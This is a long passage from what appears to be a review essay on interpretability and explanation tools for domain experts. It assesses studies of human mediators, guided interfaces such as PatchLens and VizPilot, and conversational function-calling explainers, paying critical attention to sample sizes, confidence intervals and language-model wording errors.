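The workshop also led some students to trust the technique for the wrong reason. When the researchers asked for views on it, several students declined to give one or said that their trust came from talking to the facilitators, not from the technique's output. These students at least knew where their trust came from, unlike the police officers on the street.

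Most students said they understood more about how language models produce text, but their confidence in explaining it rose for some and fell for those who had been most confident at the start. Lincroft and colleagues see the drop as a healthy correction, since the same students were making competent observations. That is plausible, though people who start near the top of a scale also have more room to move down.

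Warning users about a tool's limits may be the hardest job to hand over to a display. Researchers who use the logit lens know that it is only an approximation, but the output doesn't show this to someone who doesn't already know. In a later pilot of the PatchLens interface, ten other philosophy students had a worksheet and an introduction from an instructor. Several still forgot the difference between the two techniques they had just learned, and the group couldn't navigate the tool without outside guidance.

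### Comparing mediated and unaided use

A fair test of mediators would randomly assign domain experts to work with or without one, then have them all interpret new charts alone. A brief search found no such experiment.

The closest study, *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (Zhang, Yang and Li, 2023), divided 120 university students and staff into two equal groups. They came from many subjects, including 55 from the humanities and social sciences, and none had worked on explainable AI. Everyone first saw LIME and heatmap explanations of models that recognise objects in photographs. One group then read about the explanations for 15 minutes. The other group could ask questions in an online chat. They believed they were talking to an AI system, but a human expert typed the answers.

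Before and after this, all participants chose which of three models would be most accurate on new images. The models gave the same answers for the five images shown and differed only in their explanations, so participants couldn't choose well from the answers alone. They also rated their comprehension, acceptance and trust.

The chat improved participants' choice of model and all three ratings. Reading improved none of these and lowered acceptance. Participants thought they were talking to software, so the expert's standing can't explain the gain, though the answers could still have sounded reassuring. The better choices are the most valuable result, because confidence alone would not have improved them.

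The experiment can't show which part of the conversation helped, because the expert could explain the heatmaps, translate terms and warn about limits in the same chat. It also doesn't show how a cardiologist would do with a model of heart failure, where medical knowledge might make some answers unnecessary and others harder to accept. A follow-up by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Conversational Explanations*, did assign 60 people at random, but it replaced the expert with software.

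### The costs of a mediator

The most obvious drawback of using mediators is the time it takes. A hospital might give each doctor an hour of training, but it could not put a data scientist beside every doctor who opens a chart. People who know both the model and the field are also scarce. Even the laboratory that was building a tool for geoscientists had only a few, and a hospital that buys its software may have none.

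Dependence on a mediator is harder to see. The police managers checked their phones while the intelligence officers presented, then followed the advice. Because someone else interpreted CAS for them, they didn't need to learn about it and couldn't tell when that person stopped using it. A mediator who explains and warns can become less necessary over time, but one who only operates the tool and vouches for the results will be needed as long as the tool is in use.

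Mediators also make studies harder to interpret, because good results may owe more to the mediator than to the chart. Recruiting more participants doesn't solve this if they all have the same mediator. Suppose that $m$ mediators each run $n$ sessions, and that a share $\rho$ of the variation in scores comes from differences between mediators. The sessions then carry about as much information as

$$\frac{mn}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

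independent ones. If $\rho$ is 0.1, thirty sessions with a single mediator are worth fewer than eight, while thirty sessions shared among six mediators are worth about 21. With only one mediator, researchers can't even estimate $\rho$, because they have nobody to compare that person with.

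## Interfaces that guide the user

Designers can build some of a mediator's help into the software once, so that a mediator doesn't have to be present every time a doctor needs that help with a chart. Researchers call this built-in help "guidance." *Guided Exploration of Iterative Schedule Modifications* (2026), a study of software for railway planners, describes it as computer assistance that closes gaps in users' knowledge while leaving them in control.

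Four kinds of guidance matter for explanation tools, and each takes over a different part of a mediator's work:

| Guidance | Example with a SHAP chart | Mediator's job it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching how to read the display | A note beside a highlighted bar: "bars to the right raise the estimated risk" | Explaining the display, translating terms |
| Ordering the steps of an analysis | The ICE curve opens before the doctor can record a view about higher creatinine | Choosing the next question |
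| Choosing sensible defaults | The chart opens on today's patient and shows only the five longest bars | Operating the tool |
| Linking a conclusion back to the evidence | The doctor types a conclusion, and the software marks the evidence for or against it | Warning about limits |

Guidance also varies in how forceful it is. *DashGuide* (2025) summarizes a widely used scale with three degrees. Orienting guidance points out where to look, directing guidance offers a choice of next steps, and prescribing guidance leads the user through a fixed sequence.

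### Teaching people to read a chart

*Hey Dashboard!* (Dhanoa, Molina León and colleagues, 2026) presents Diana, an assistant for business dashboards, which are screens with several linked charts. Users can circle part of a chart and then type or speak a question. Diana answers in text or speech and highlights the relevant part of the screen. It has information about the layout but no access to the underlying data, so it can explain how to find a figure but can't supply it. One user liked this because "sometimes you write and you get the answer" without learning how you got it.

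Twelve people from university departments such as economics and finance tried ten tasks on a sales dashboard. All had a written guide of three and a half pages, and six also had Diana. The six with only the guide left five of their 60 tasks unsolved and got ten wrong. They often added up figures on paper because they didn't know the dashboard could total selected points. The Diana group left one task unsolved and was more accurate overall. By the ninth task, an easy one, nobody in that group needed to ask for help.

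The comparison is somewhat tilted in Diana's favour. Its users had a five-minute training session first, and three of the six were experienced with dashboards, while the other group had one expert and one intermediate user. With groups this small, these differences could explain part of the gap.

The browser extension VizPilot (Gnanavel and Wang, 2026) generates the lesson automatically. It passes a chart's code and image to a language model, which produces a series of one-sentence explanations. As the user scrolls through them, the software highlights the part of the chart that each sentence describes and dims the rest. The chart's developer can correct the sentences before publishing them.

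Sixteen people, mostly young and from fields such as computer science and mathematics, answered four questions about one complicated chart with VizPilot and four about another with a plain text description. They averaged 3.75 correct answers with VizPilot and 3.62 with the text. Both scores are close to the maximum of four, so the test couldn't have shown much improvement in accuracy. Participants were faster with VizPilot (194 seconds against 263) and found it less mentally demanding. One said that moving back and forth between the text and the picture "makes me very tired".

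Both tools teach people how to read charts rather than how to interpret models. The charts in the two user studies showed sales, sequences of events and simulated financial contracts. Gnanavel and Wang also generated a lesson for RuleMatrix, a display of the rules behind a model, but they didn't test it on users. A similar lesson could teach a doctor that the creatinine bar means 15 points, but the doctor might still assume that more creatinine would raise the predicted risk further. In the 2023 survey by Xuan and colleagues, people who were good at answering questions that an explanation could settle were no better at recognizing questions it couldn't.

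### Putting the steps in order

Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Without Code*, studied DashAI, a tool that teaches model explanations and lets people train and explain models by clicking through menus. Ten machine-learning novices and ten experts used it to produce three explanations of a model: a partial dependence plot, a SHAP chart, and a ranking of features by how much shuffling each feature's values worsens the model's performance.

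Between 80% and 100% of participants succeeded at each explanation task, but success only meant getting the explanation onto the screen and interpreting it aloud, whether or not the interpretation was correct. Everyone had first watched a video on how to interpret all three displays. The figures therefore show that people can operate the tool after a lesson.

The study also compared two orders of work. Half of the participants produced and discussed one explanation at a time, and the other half produced all three before discussing them. The two groups' satisfaction ratings didn't differ significantly, but with ten people in each group, only a large difference would have shown up. The ratings also don't measure which order led to better interpretations. Novices tended to rate the explanations more highly than experts, who more often found them incomplete.

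### Experiments by drag and drop

PatchLens, the interface that Lincroft and colleagues built after their workshop with philosophy students, gives its users more guidance than any of these tools. It lets them experiment on a language model's internals. Besides the logit lens, it offers activation patching, which tests whether the model uses the information the lens reveals.

In the main example, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", and the same sentence about the Colosseum with "Rome". PatchLens draws a grid for each prompt, with a row for every word or word piece and a column for every layer. Each cell shows the word closest to the model's state at that point. The user drags a cell from the Eiffel Tower grid onto the same layer of the Colosseum grid. The software reruns the Colosseum prompt with only that state replaced and shows the result in a third grid.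 If the model now answers "Paris", the copied state was enough to change the answer. This doesn't prove that the model stores the information only there, or that the same spot matters for other prompts.

A guided activity leads users through such experiments in nine units, with 18 example prompts that the researchers checked in advance. Each unit gives a task, explains the idea behind it and suggests that users try a prompt of their own. Hints appear only on request. The first hints show where to look, and the last one loads a working experiment.

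Lincroft and colleagues tested PatchLens on 61 people recruited online, none with a formal background in AI. They randomly assigned 32 to PatchLens and 29 to Transformer Explainer, a popular teaching tool that shows the parts of a small language model as a flow diagram. Transformer Explainer also lets people enter their own text. Afterwards everyone answered 13 multiple-choice questions about how language models produce text.

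| | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 of 32 | 1 of 29 |
| Prompts written from scratch | 78 | 1 |
| Median mental demand (0 to 10) | 7 | 8 |
| Average rating of own understanding (1 to 5) | 3.45 | 3.30 |

The difference in prompts is large, but the two tools encouraged different behaviour. PatchLens shows nothing until the user runs a prompt, and every unit suggested writing one. Transformer Explainer opens with an example already running. The result shows that people without training will experiment if a tool gives them a reason to and shows them how, but it doesn't show that they learned more by doing so.

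PatchLens users also rated their understanding slightly higher, although they scored lower. The difference in ratings could be due to chance, but there is no sign that running experiments made people more aware of what they didn't know. The two groups also had different complaints. Trouble operating the interface was mentioned by 35% of PatchLens users and 10% of Transformer Explainer users, while 10% and 45%, respectively, complained about jargon or missing background knowledge.

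No group used PatchLens without its guided activity, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the guidance from that of the techniques. The participants were also lay users, who lacked the knowledge a cardiologist would bring to a risk model.

### Why an inconclusive result isn't a tie

The PatchLens group scored 1.22 questions lower on average than the Transformer Explainer group, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.78 lower to 0.34 higher. Because the interval includes zero, chance could account for the difference. But the interval also includes a lead of nearly three questions for Transformer Explainer, so the result doesn't show that the tools teach equally well.

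To show that two tools are about equally good, researchers have to decide beforehand how large a difference they would still consider negligible. If they chose a difference of one question, the whole interval would have to lie between −1 and +1, but this one extends far below −1.

The study was too small for such a conclusion. The width of the interval implies a standard error of about 0.78 questions. The smallest true difference that a study has an 80% chance of detecting is about

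$$(1.96 + 0.84) \times 0.78 \approx 2.2 \text{ questions}.$$

The researchers could therefore easily have missed a real difference of one or two questions. Even if the tools were exactly equal, the researchers would have needed roughly 200 people per group for a good chance of fitting the interval between −1 and +1.

The interval rules out a PatchLens lead of more than about a third of a question. Lincroft and colleagues also found that one test question used the term "weights", which Transformer Explainer teaches and the PatchLens activity doesn't. Without that question the gap shrinks to 0.91, so part of it may reflect vocabulary rather than understanding. They don't claim that the two tools differ or that they are equal.

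### Sliders, labels and edited birds

Many interfaces make the explanation interactive but leave the user to decide what to do next. Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, tested three ways of making explanations interactive with 24 people, whose expertise in machine learning and in birds ranged from low to high. Participants saw mock-up explanations of a model that identifies birds from photographs, and had about two minutes with each to work out which parts of the bird mattered most and least.

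- **Filtering.** A slider hid the less important parts of the explanation. Twelve participants said this made it less overwhelming.
- **Overlays.** Pointing at a spot brought up the name of the body part, or pointing at a name marked the spot. Eighteen people liked this, and participants rated it the easiest way to connect the picture with the terms.
- **Counterfactual edits.** Six menus changed features of the bird, such as the colour of its wing, and the prediction and explanation changed in response.

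The edits were the most informative and caused the most trouble. They helped twenty participants get a general idea of how the model reasoned. Some participants used them to test a chart they hadn't understood, and six then read it more accurately. But the six menus, with two options each, could produce 64 different birds, and twelve participants felt overwhelmed. Eleven couldn't tell which edit had caused which change. In 61 of the 72 trials, participants guarded against this by making one edit and undoing it before trying another.

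Panigrahi and colleagues suggest letting users make only one edit at a time. This makes each effect clear but hides interactions. In the worked SHAP example, creatinine alone raises the expected risk by 10 points and age alone by 5, but together they raise it by 25. Someone who could change only one feature at a time would expect a combined increase of 15 points. A designer could start users with single edits and let them combine two later.

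The published results are ratings and comments, so they don't show how often participants identified the right parts. Ratings of how well people understood the model didn't differ significantly between the interactive and static versions. That fits the survey of user studies *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), which found that interactive explanations had mixed effects on understanding.

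Panigrahi and colleagues also recommend a default view that users can understand without adjusting any controls. Busy experts may not look past it. In *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (2026), experts who reviewed explanations of recommended machine settings consistently skipped the detailed attributions and went straight to the recommendation. The developers responded by putting a one-sentence summary first, rounding figures (165 bar instead of 166.8) and leaving out the raw SHAP values, which practitioners hadn't found helpful. The new version is surely easier to read, but an engineer who doubts a recommendation now has less to check it against. Moving the SHAP values to a second screen would have kept the explanation easy to read and still let engineers check the recommendation.

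### Checking a conclusion against the chart

A default view can't correct a conclusion the user has already drawn. *Enhancing XAI Interpretation through a Reverse Mapping from Insights to Visualizations* (Nuthalapati, Hinds and colleagues, 2025) proposes software that starts from that conclusion. The user looks at a SHAP chart and types what it seems to show. A language model turns the sentence into a precise claim, and the user clarifies anything vague through menus. The software then highlights the relevant part of the chart and adds another kind of chart if it would suit the claim better.

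For example, a user looks at a plot for a diabetes model and writes that blood pressure contributes to the disease's progression in most patients. The software restates this as a claim that more patients have a positive score for blood pressure than a negative one. It then draws the two groups side by side, and the negative group is larger.

Twenty-five people tried the prototype online without supervision. When they had missed an error in a statement, they caught it 56% of the time after seeing the annotated charts. That is encouraging for a tool people used without help, but the study had no comparison group that looked at the original chart a second time, which might also have exposed some errors. Three more people tried the prototype in supervised interviews. All three said it encouraged careful thinking, but they also found that the added chart sometimes had no clear connection to what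 they had written.

This approach could catch the creatinine mistake. If a doctor wrote that higher creatinine pushes the risk up further, the software could plot creatinine against its SHAP values for many patients. In the made-up model B, the risk falls again above 2.0 mg/dL, so the points would probably fall there too. Claims about treatment are harder to handle. The prototype recognises three types of claim: reading a value, comparing features, and relating a feature's values to its scores. If a doctor wrote that lowering creatinine would help the patient, the software might turn this into a claim about scores and appear to confirm it. It would need to reply instead that no chart of this model can show whether lowering creatinine would help.

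### Whether guidance steers people

All four kinds of guidance depend on a designer's view of what users should notice. A doctor who follows the designer's steps may reach the designer's conclusion and believe they reached it independently. That would be a serious loss, because specialists are valuable partly for noticing what the designer didn't expect.

Some evidence supports this worry. People's prompts in PatchLens often copied the form of the tutorial's examples. One unit showed that the model knows nothing about a user beyond what the prompt contains by asking it to name a favourite colour that the user claimed to have mentioned earlier. One participant then tried the same thing with a favourite kind of pet. Lincroft and colleagues conclude that users came to choose their own subjects, but the tutorial still supplied the form of the question.

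People may also follow suggestions more readily when they have more reason to be careful. *Guided By AI* (Ha, Monadjemi and Ottley, 2024) found that people exploring data accepted more of an AI's suggestions on a harder task, even though those suggestions were less accurate. The suggestions don't seem to have narrowed people's search, since participants who used them throughout looked at more data points, and more varied ones. But those participants may have been more diligent to begin with.

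An interface can influence how people feel about its advice just by naming a source. In *Guidance Source Matters*, Narechania, Endert and Sinha (2025) had people choose columns of an unfamiliar dataset for a business report. Everyone who could ask for guidance had access to the same ten suggestions, three of them irrelevant, but the software attributed them to an AI, a human expert, a group of analysts or nobody. People who thought the suggestions came from an AI reported both more benefit and more regret.

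The best reply to the objection is that guidance can suggest what to examine without suggesting the answer. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) tested both kinds of guidance on 290 lay people. Participants saw 16 words and judged whether a given theme connected some of them. Some got a recommendation, with or without an explanation, from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Others got tools for exploring the evidence and its uncertainty, but no recommendation. A control group got no help.

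Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, but the amount of evidence people needed before saying "yes" did. Benk and Miller measured this threshold as

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[Z(H) + Z(F)],$$

where $H$ is the share of real themes that people accepted, $F$ is the share of false ones they accepted, and $Z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Zero is neutral, and higher values mean more caution. Recommendations alone lowered the threshold by 0.19 compared with the control group, and recommendations with explanations lowered it by 0.34. For someone who accepts 40% of real themes and 2% of false ones, a drop of 0.34 with no change in skill would raise those shares to about 54% and 4%. In a criminal investigation, that would mean finding more culprits and accusing twice as many innocent people.

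When participants had the exploration tools but no recommendation, the threshold fell by only 0.09, which could be chance, though as with PatchLens, this doesn't prove the effect was zero. These participants also took the longest, at 48.5 seconds per judgement compared with 28.9 for those who had only a recommendation. The control group was very cautious, so the recommendations moved people closer to neutral, and the lower thresholds were not necessarily worse. Participants who knew more about the task were better at it, but their thresholds weren't more stable. Benk and Miller take this as a warning about experts, though they recruited no professionals.

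*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, describes the same approach under the name "evaluative AI". The software presents evidence for and against several possibilities, and the clinician decides. Diana applies a similar principle to charts by explaining how to find an answer without giving it.

Unguided charts also direct attention. A SHAP chart with its longest bar at the top draws users to one feature, and the people who looked at Alex's credit score without guidance invented their own rules, many of them wrong. A fair test would therefore compare guided users with unguided ones. Researchers could give a model a fault that the guided steps don't cover, then check whether specialists find it less often with guidance than without. If they do, the designer could keep the lessons on reading the display but make the fixed steps optional.

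## Explanations in words, written by software

A guided interface offers only the help its designer planned. Conversational tools let users type a question in their own words and get an answer in sentences, which is much closer to asking a colleague.

### From a question to an answer

In an example from *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026), a user asks what a heart-disease model predicted for patient 42 and which features contributed most. A tool of this kind handles the question in four steps:

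1. The software sends a language model the question, the conversation so far and a list of functions it can use. For each function, the list gives a name, a description of when to use it, and the details it needs, such as a patient number.
2. The language model chooses functions and fills in the details. Here it would return `predict(patient_id=42)` and `feature_importance_patient(patient_id=42)`.
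3. Ordinary code runs these functions on the real heart-disease model. The second one computes SHAP values.
4. The language model puts the results into sentences, or the software inserts them into fixed templates.

This technique is known as function calling or tool calling. The figures come from the heart-disease model, since the language model does no calculations about the patient.

A language model can also make up an explanation. If someone gives it a patient's blood values and the 45% risk from the worked SHAP example and asks for the reason, it might answer that creatinine is high, which suggests poor kidney function. That is medically sound, but the language model has no access to the risk model and could give the same answer even if the risk model ignored creatinine.

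Function calling avoids this problem but can still fail at every step:

| Step | Possible error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a function | The tool answers a different question | It ranks features for all patients, not for this one |
| Filling in details | The function gets the wrong input | It looks up patient 24 |
| Running the explanation method | The method gives a misleading result | It treats related blood values as independent |
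| Wording the result | The sentence adds a claim | "So lowering creatinine would help" |

### Earlier conversational tools

In *Mediators*, Feldhus, Ravichandran and Möller (2022) proposed software, which they called a "mediator", that would explain language-processing models in conversation. It would have to understand the user's question, choose from a pool of explanation methods, answer briefly, and keep track of what the user already knew.

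Their example is a phrase from a public dataset of film reviews, "the year's best and most unpredictable comedy", which a model rates as positive. Feature attribution picks out "best" and "unpredictable" as the most important words. Another method finds that replacing "best" with "finest" makes the model rate the phrase as negative, which is clearly a fault. Their free-text explanation, that unpredictable comedies are funny, sounds sensible but gives no hint of the fault. Feldhus and colleagues warned that free-text explanations alone could cause unwarranted trust, because developers usually train the models that write them to match reasons people find acceptable.

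TalkToModel, which Slack and colleagues introduced in the same year, was an early working system. It used a trained language model to translate questions into a special-purpose grammar, then presented the results in fixed templates. At best it translated 76.8% of questions correctly. Templates rarely misstate a result, but each new dataset needed its own grammar and training examples. Systems of this kind also struggled with follow-up questions that relied on something said earlier.

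*SimXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaced TalkToModel's conversational part with a single language model that calls functions. In a study with 30 people, users of the new version completed tasks more accurately and in fewer turns. Both versions used the same explanation methods, so the improvement came from the new conversational part.

### Three energy specialists working alone

In *Explainability Assistant*, published in September 2026, Krjutškov, Barbu and colleagues tested a function-calling tool on three specialists in building energy management and policy. The specialists had 10 to 20 years of experience and described their familiarity with machine learning as intermediate to expert, so they probably knew more about models than most building managers do.

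The model forecast a commercial building's hourly energy use from the indoor temperature, the outdoor temperature and recent consumption. The specialists compared two ways of examining it: a dashboard with tabs, SHAP charts and sliders, and the Explainability Assistant, which answered typed questions. They worked without a facilitator, using links to both tools, written instructions and an online form that they filled in whenever it suited them.

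For each tool, they answered five questions about one forecast:

- What is the prediction?
- Which feature contributed the most to it?
- How would it change if the indoor temperature changed to 20 degrees?
- How large is the prediction's error?
- What is another example of how the prediction can change?

The specialists got 14 of 15 answers right (93%) with the dashboard and all 15 (100%) with the assistant, a difference of one answer. They all used the dashboard first, so they had already practised the same five questions on another forecast before using the assistant. That practice could easily account for one more correct answer.

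The perfect score came from only three people, so it is weak evidence about other specialists. By the formula for clean runs, it is compatible with up to 63% of similar specialists making at least one mistake. Nobody observed the sessions, so the study also can't show how the specialists phrased their questions or how often the assistant misunderstood them.

Experienced specialists got nearly everything right with either tool and only written instructions, which may be the more useful result. But the tasks were easy. A person could answer all five by finding or producing the right figure with the tool, although Krjutškov and colleagues describe the tasks as combining predictions, explanations and domain knowledge. No question asked whether to trust the forecast or what to do about it.

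All three specialists gave the assistant the top rating of 5 for ease of use and for wanting to use it again. They rated the dashboard from 2 to 5 for ease of use and from 2 to 4 for wanting to use it again. Their ratings for trust in the assistant and understanding of how it works ranged from 3 to 5. The researchers interpret these lower ratings as healthy caution, but the ratings could also mean that some specialists didn't know what the assistant was doing.

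### What 94% parsing accuracy means

Parsing accuracy is the share of questions for which the language model chooses exactly the right functions and details. Krjutškov and colleagues report 94% for the Explainability Assistant, the best result among four language models on a set of 100 test questions. The other three scored between 74% and 91% across two such sets. The weakest results are no better than TalkToModel's 76.8%, so function calling doesn't guarantee an improvement. This comparison is approximate because the two systems faced different test questions.

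The researchers wrote 20 of the 100 questions by hand. A language model generated the other 80, and people checked and corrected them. Energy specialists might phrase their questions less clearly. But the four models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

Even at 94% accuracy, errors add up over a conversation. If they occur independently, the chance that the tool parses all $n$ questions correctly is $0.94^n$, which is 73% for five questions and 54% for ten. Many of these errors do little harm if users notice them, and the tool helps by listing the functions it is about to run and describing its plan in a sentence. An engineer who asked about hour 55 can see that the tool looked up hour 33. It is harder to notice that the tool ranked features for the whole dataset when the question was about one forecast, because both answers list the same features.

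### The same assistant in healthcare

Barbu and colleagues adapted the assistant to a heart-disease model and compared it with a dashboard again, this time with five people from healthcare, including medical students, practising clinicians and public health researchers. Neither tool was clearly better. Participants found the assistant easier to start using, and its answers kept more clearly to one patient. The dashboard let them see information about one patient and about the whole model together, and it kept the model visibly separate from the chat. The three participants interviewed afterwards all wanted a single tool that combined the two.

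In this version, the language model never receives the results. It writes a sentence about what it will do, then code runs the functions and fixed templates display the output. This keeps patient records away from the company that runs the language model and prevents the language model from misquoting a SHAP value. But the language model also can't point out that a result looks odd or relate it to the doctor's question. The doctor still has to interpret the output, much as with an ordinary chart.

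A fixed set of questions and answers may be harder for a chatbot to outperform than a dashboard, and it is far cheaper to run than a chatbot. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) compares conversational help with such a set. Its preliminary results leave open whether conversation improves people's performance.

### Correcting a misreading

A tool can answer a new question correctly and leave an old misunderstanding in place. In the interviews about leaky explanations, people who got the right information from a chatbot often continued to misread their original chart. Xuan and colleagues therefore built the Explanation Navigator, which takes into account the chart that the user is looking at. For each question, it does the following:

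1. It identifies what the user wants to know.
2. It checks whether the current chart can answer that.
3. If not, it explains why the chart can't.
4. It shows another explanation that can, and explains why that one fits.

If someone looking at ICE curves asks which feature mattered most, the Navigator explains that the curves can't rank features because each curve varies one feature and keeps the others fixed. It then shows a SHAP chart. The design draws on research into "refutation texts", which state a mistaken belief, explain why it is wrong and give the correct alternative. These texts tend to change people's minds more effectively than correct information alone.

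The researchers wrote a knowledge base for the language model so that it doesn't have to work out the limits of each chart. It records what each method is for, how it works and what people can't infer from it, including mistakes from the interviews. As in the other tools, code computes the explanations.

They tested the Navigator online with 316 people, most of whom had little technical knowledge. In the survey, 71% reported less than moderate familiarity with AI. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a feature-attribution chart or ICE curves for a credit-scoring model, and to one of three conditions:

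- **Chart only.** People saw the chart with a short note about what it shows.
- **Limits explained.** They could also question a chatbot that carried out the first three steps.
- **Full Navigator.** Their chatbot carried out all four.

People with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each of two practice applicants. The researchers then took the chatbot away, and everyone answered ten questions about two new applicants. Four of the questions could be answered from the chart, and the right answer to the other six was "cannot tell from this explanation".

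| Correct answers | Chart only | Limits explained | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution, all questions | 49.3% | 61.5% | 76.0% |
| Feature attribution, unanswerable questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE curves, all questions | 40.1% | 49.2% | 72.0% |
| ICE curves, unanswerable questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

People kept these large improvements after the chatbot was gone. They had evidently become better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Choosing "cannot tell" more often would have improved their accuracy on the unanswerable questions but reduced it on the answerable ones. With feature attribution, accuracy on the answerable questions instead rose from 67.6% with only the chart to 80.4% with the full Navigator.

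The overall scores for feature attribution, 49.3% for the chart alone and 76.0% for the full Navigator, don't quite match the separate scores for answerable and unanswerable questions. With four answerable and six unanswerable questions, the averages should be 44.3% and 71.6%. The improvement is about 27 points either way.

Comparing the two chatbots gives the clearest evidence, because both groups practised for a similar time (6.4 and 7.4 minutes on average). Adding the fourth step raised accuracy on unanswerable questions by 16 points for feature attribution and 26 for ICE curves. People seem to benefit from seeing where the answer can be found, as well as why their chart can't supply it. The chart-only group is a weaker comparison because its members had no conversation to learn from, while the chatbot instructions told people to look for what the chart could and couldn't show. No group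 had a chatbot that only supplied the right chart, so the experiment didn't measure the effect of that alone.

People using the full Navigator still got more than a third of the unanswerable questions wrong, even though they took the test straight after practising. The language model also made mistakes, choosing a suitable function for only 83 of the 100 user questions that the researchers checked. People asked about twelve questions each, so the model probably chose an unsuitable function at least once for most of them.

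The researchers haven't tested the Navigator on domain experts. A short message about how a curve was made might not correct a misreading based on years of medical knowledge.

### Breadmaking

*Explaining Complex ML Models to Domain Experts Using LLM & Visualization* (Twitchell, Katsirelos and colleagues, 2025) added a chat assistant to a model of French breadmaking. The model was a Bayesian network, built from 287 observations, that linked 27 measurements such as the stickiness of the dough and the colour of the bread. Users clicked on a diagram of the network to run an analysis, such as estimating how one measurement affects another. GPT-4 then summarised the result and answered questions about it.

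Three modellers and one domain expert gave feedback in three video sessions of about an hour. The expert, an agricultural researcher with over ten years' experience of breadmaking, stood in for the industry's own specialists. In the final session, the expert used the tool together with a modeller, so the study has no results from a domain expert working alone.

Two participants found the assistant useful for recording and summarising what they had done. One called it "especially useful to keep track of the tests". The main complaint was length, and the modellers tended to ignore long technical answers. One participant wrote that someone who knew what each computation meant wouldn't need the full explanation. A baker who had never heard of a conditional independence test might need more explanation.

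Participants had more serious doubts about the assistant's statements on bread. One participant noticed inconsistencies when the assistant discussed the nature of a measurement, such as whether bakers can control it. The quality of its answers also depended on how the researchers described the network, and even on whether the measurement names were in English or French.

One of the published answers goes too far in its explanation. A test had found that the colour and thickness of bread were related even after taking crispiness into account. The assistant explained this correctly, then added that changing the colour might unintentionally change the thickness. The test doesn't show that. If a hotter oven affected both, for example, a baker could darken the crust with a glaze without changing the thickness. Twitchell and colleagues mention the answer's length but not this problem.

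The researchers warn that poor answers about breadmaking could damage experts' trust in the model if the experts don't distinguish the model from the chat. The healthcare participants who liked having the two visibly separate may have had a similar concern. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the researchers gave it only simple instructions, so a newer assistant would probably be more concise and know more about bread. Better general knowledge might also make it more likely to add plausible advice that the analysis doesn't support.

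### Planning an afternoon

A larger study compared a language model with fixed templates. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, asked 131 lay people to plan a family's afternoon. There were 19 possible goals, each worth points, but not enough time for all of them. For instance, cooking dinner might conflict with taking the children to a match. Planning software worked out which goals conflicted and which ones someone would have to give up to achieve another. These explanations concern a planner rather than a model trained on data, but here too code computes the answer and a language model words it.

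The template group chose questions from a menu and got standard answers. The other group could type questions or click on suggestions. That second group found the explanations significantly more helpful for improving their plans and making the task easier.

The language-model group's plans were hardly any better, averaging 20.8 points out of a possible 27, compared with 20.5 for the template group. The spread of the scores implies a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse to 1.8 points better, so a large advantage is unlikely on this task. People in the language-model group who asked more questions tended to score higher, which wasn't true of the template group. That could mean that putting more effort into the conversation helped people plan, or that more motivated people both asked more and planned better.

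In a pilot study, lay users struggled to think of questions, so the researchers added the suggested questions. These made up 62% of the questions in the language-model group. Of 100 questions checked by hand, the software had interpreted 91 correctly, and most errors only led the user to clarify the question. Nobody measured whether the language model's summaries of the conflicts were accurate. Fouilhé and colleagues expect domain experts to ask more complicated questions and so to benefit more, but they haven't tested this.

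### Fluent but false

A language model can misstate a result even when it has been given that result. Nguyen and colleagues checked 71 answers from SimXAI against the output of the functions. The output fully supported 93.6% of the answers about a model of sentiment and 91.5% of those about a model of heart rate. The remaining 6% to 9% contained something the output didn't support. The language model was small by current standards, so a larger one might do better.

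These figures measure only the wording. If a SHAP calculation is misleading because two blood values are closely related, a sentence that reports it accurately will give the doctor the same misleading result. The sentence may also hide warning signs, since a specialist might notice two suspiciously similar bars on a chart but can't see them in a sentence that names only the longest one.

Errors are more common when a language model has to work out what a pattern means. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this with Boltz-1, a model that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. They used software that splits the model's internal activity into features, each active at certain places along a protein. They gave a language model examples of where each feature was active, and it wrote a one-sentence label for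 the feature.

Most labels made two claims. One named an amino acid, a building block of proteins, and the other named a context, such as "proline at structural boundaries". The researchers tested the claims separately with ordinary code. For the context, they calculated

$$\text{enrichment} = \frac{\text{share in the context, where the feature is active}}{\text{share in the context, everywhere}},$$

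counting only the named amino acid. A value above 1 supports the label, provided that chance can't account for it.

The test covered 17 features. Every claim about an amino acid held up, which isn't surprising, since the examples given to the language model included the amino acids. Only 11 of the 16 testable claims about context held up, though two of the five failures involved too few cases to be conclusive.

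The proline label was one of the clearer failures. Among the prolines where the feature was active, 29% were at structural boundaries, compared with about 31% of all prolines (an enrichment of 0.94). The feature was active on 86.5% of all prolines, so it mostly detects proline. Another label, for a histidine in a short sequence found in certain enzymes, was far more accurate. About 53% of the histidines where that feature was active belonged to the sequence, compared with roughly 0.5% of all histidines.

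The two labels are equally fluent. Proline often interrupts the regular coils in proteins, so a biologist would probably find the false label convincing. Anyone who checked a few examples would find proline every time, which would make the false half of the label more believable too. No biologists judged the labels in this study, so we don't know how many would have been misled.

A second language model may not catch such errors. To test whether a feature's examples had anything in common, the researchers also asked a language model to pick the odd one out of five stretches of protein. It was right 34.3% of the time, compared with 36.3% for a simple rule that compared only the amino acids. When the odd one out had the same main amino acid as the others, the language model scored 15.3%, no better than guessing. It seems not to have used the context, which is where the labels were wrong.

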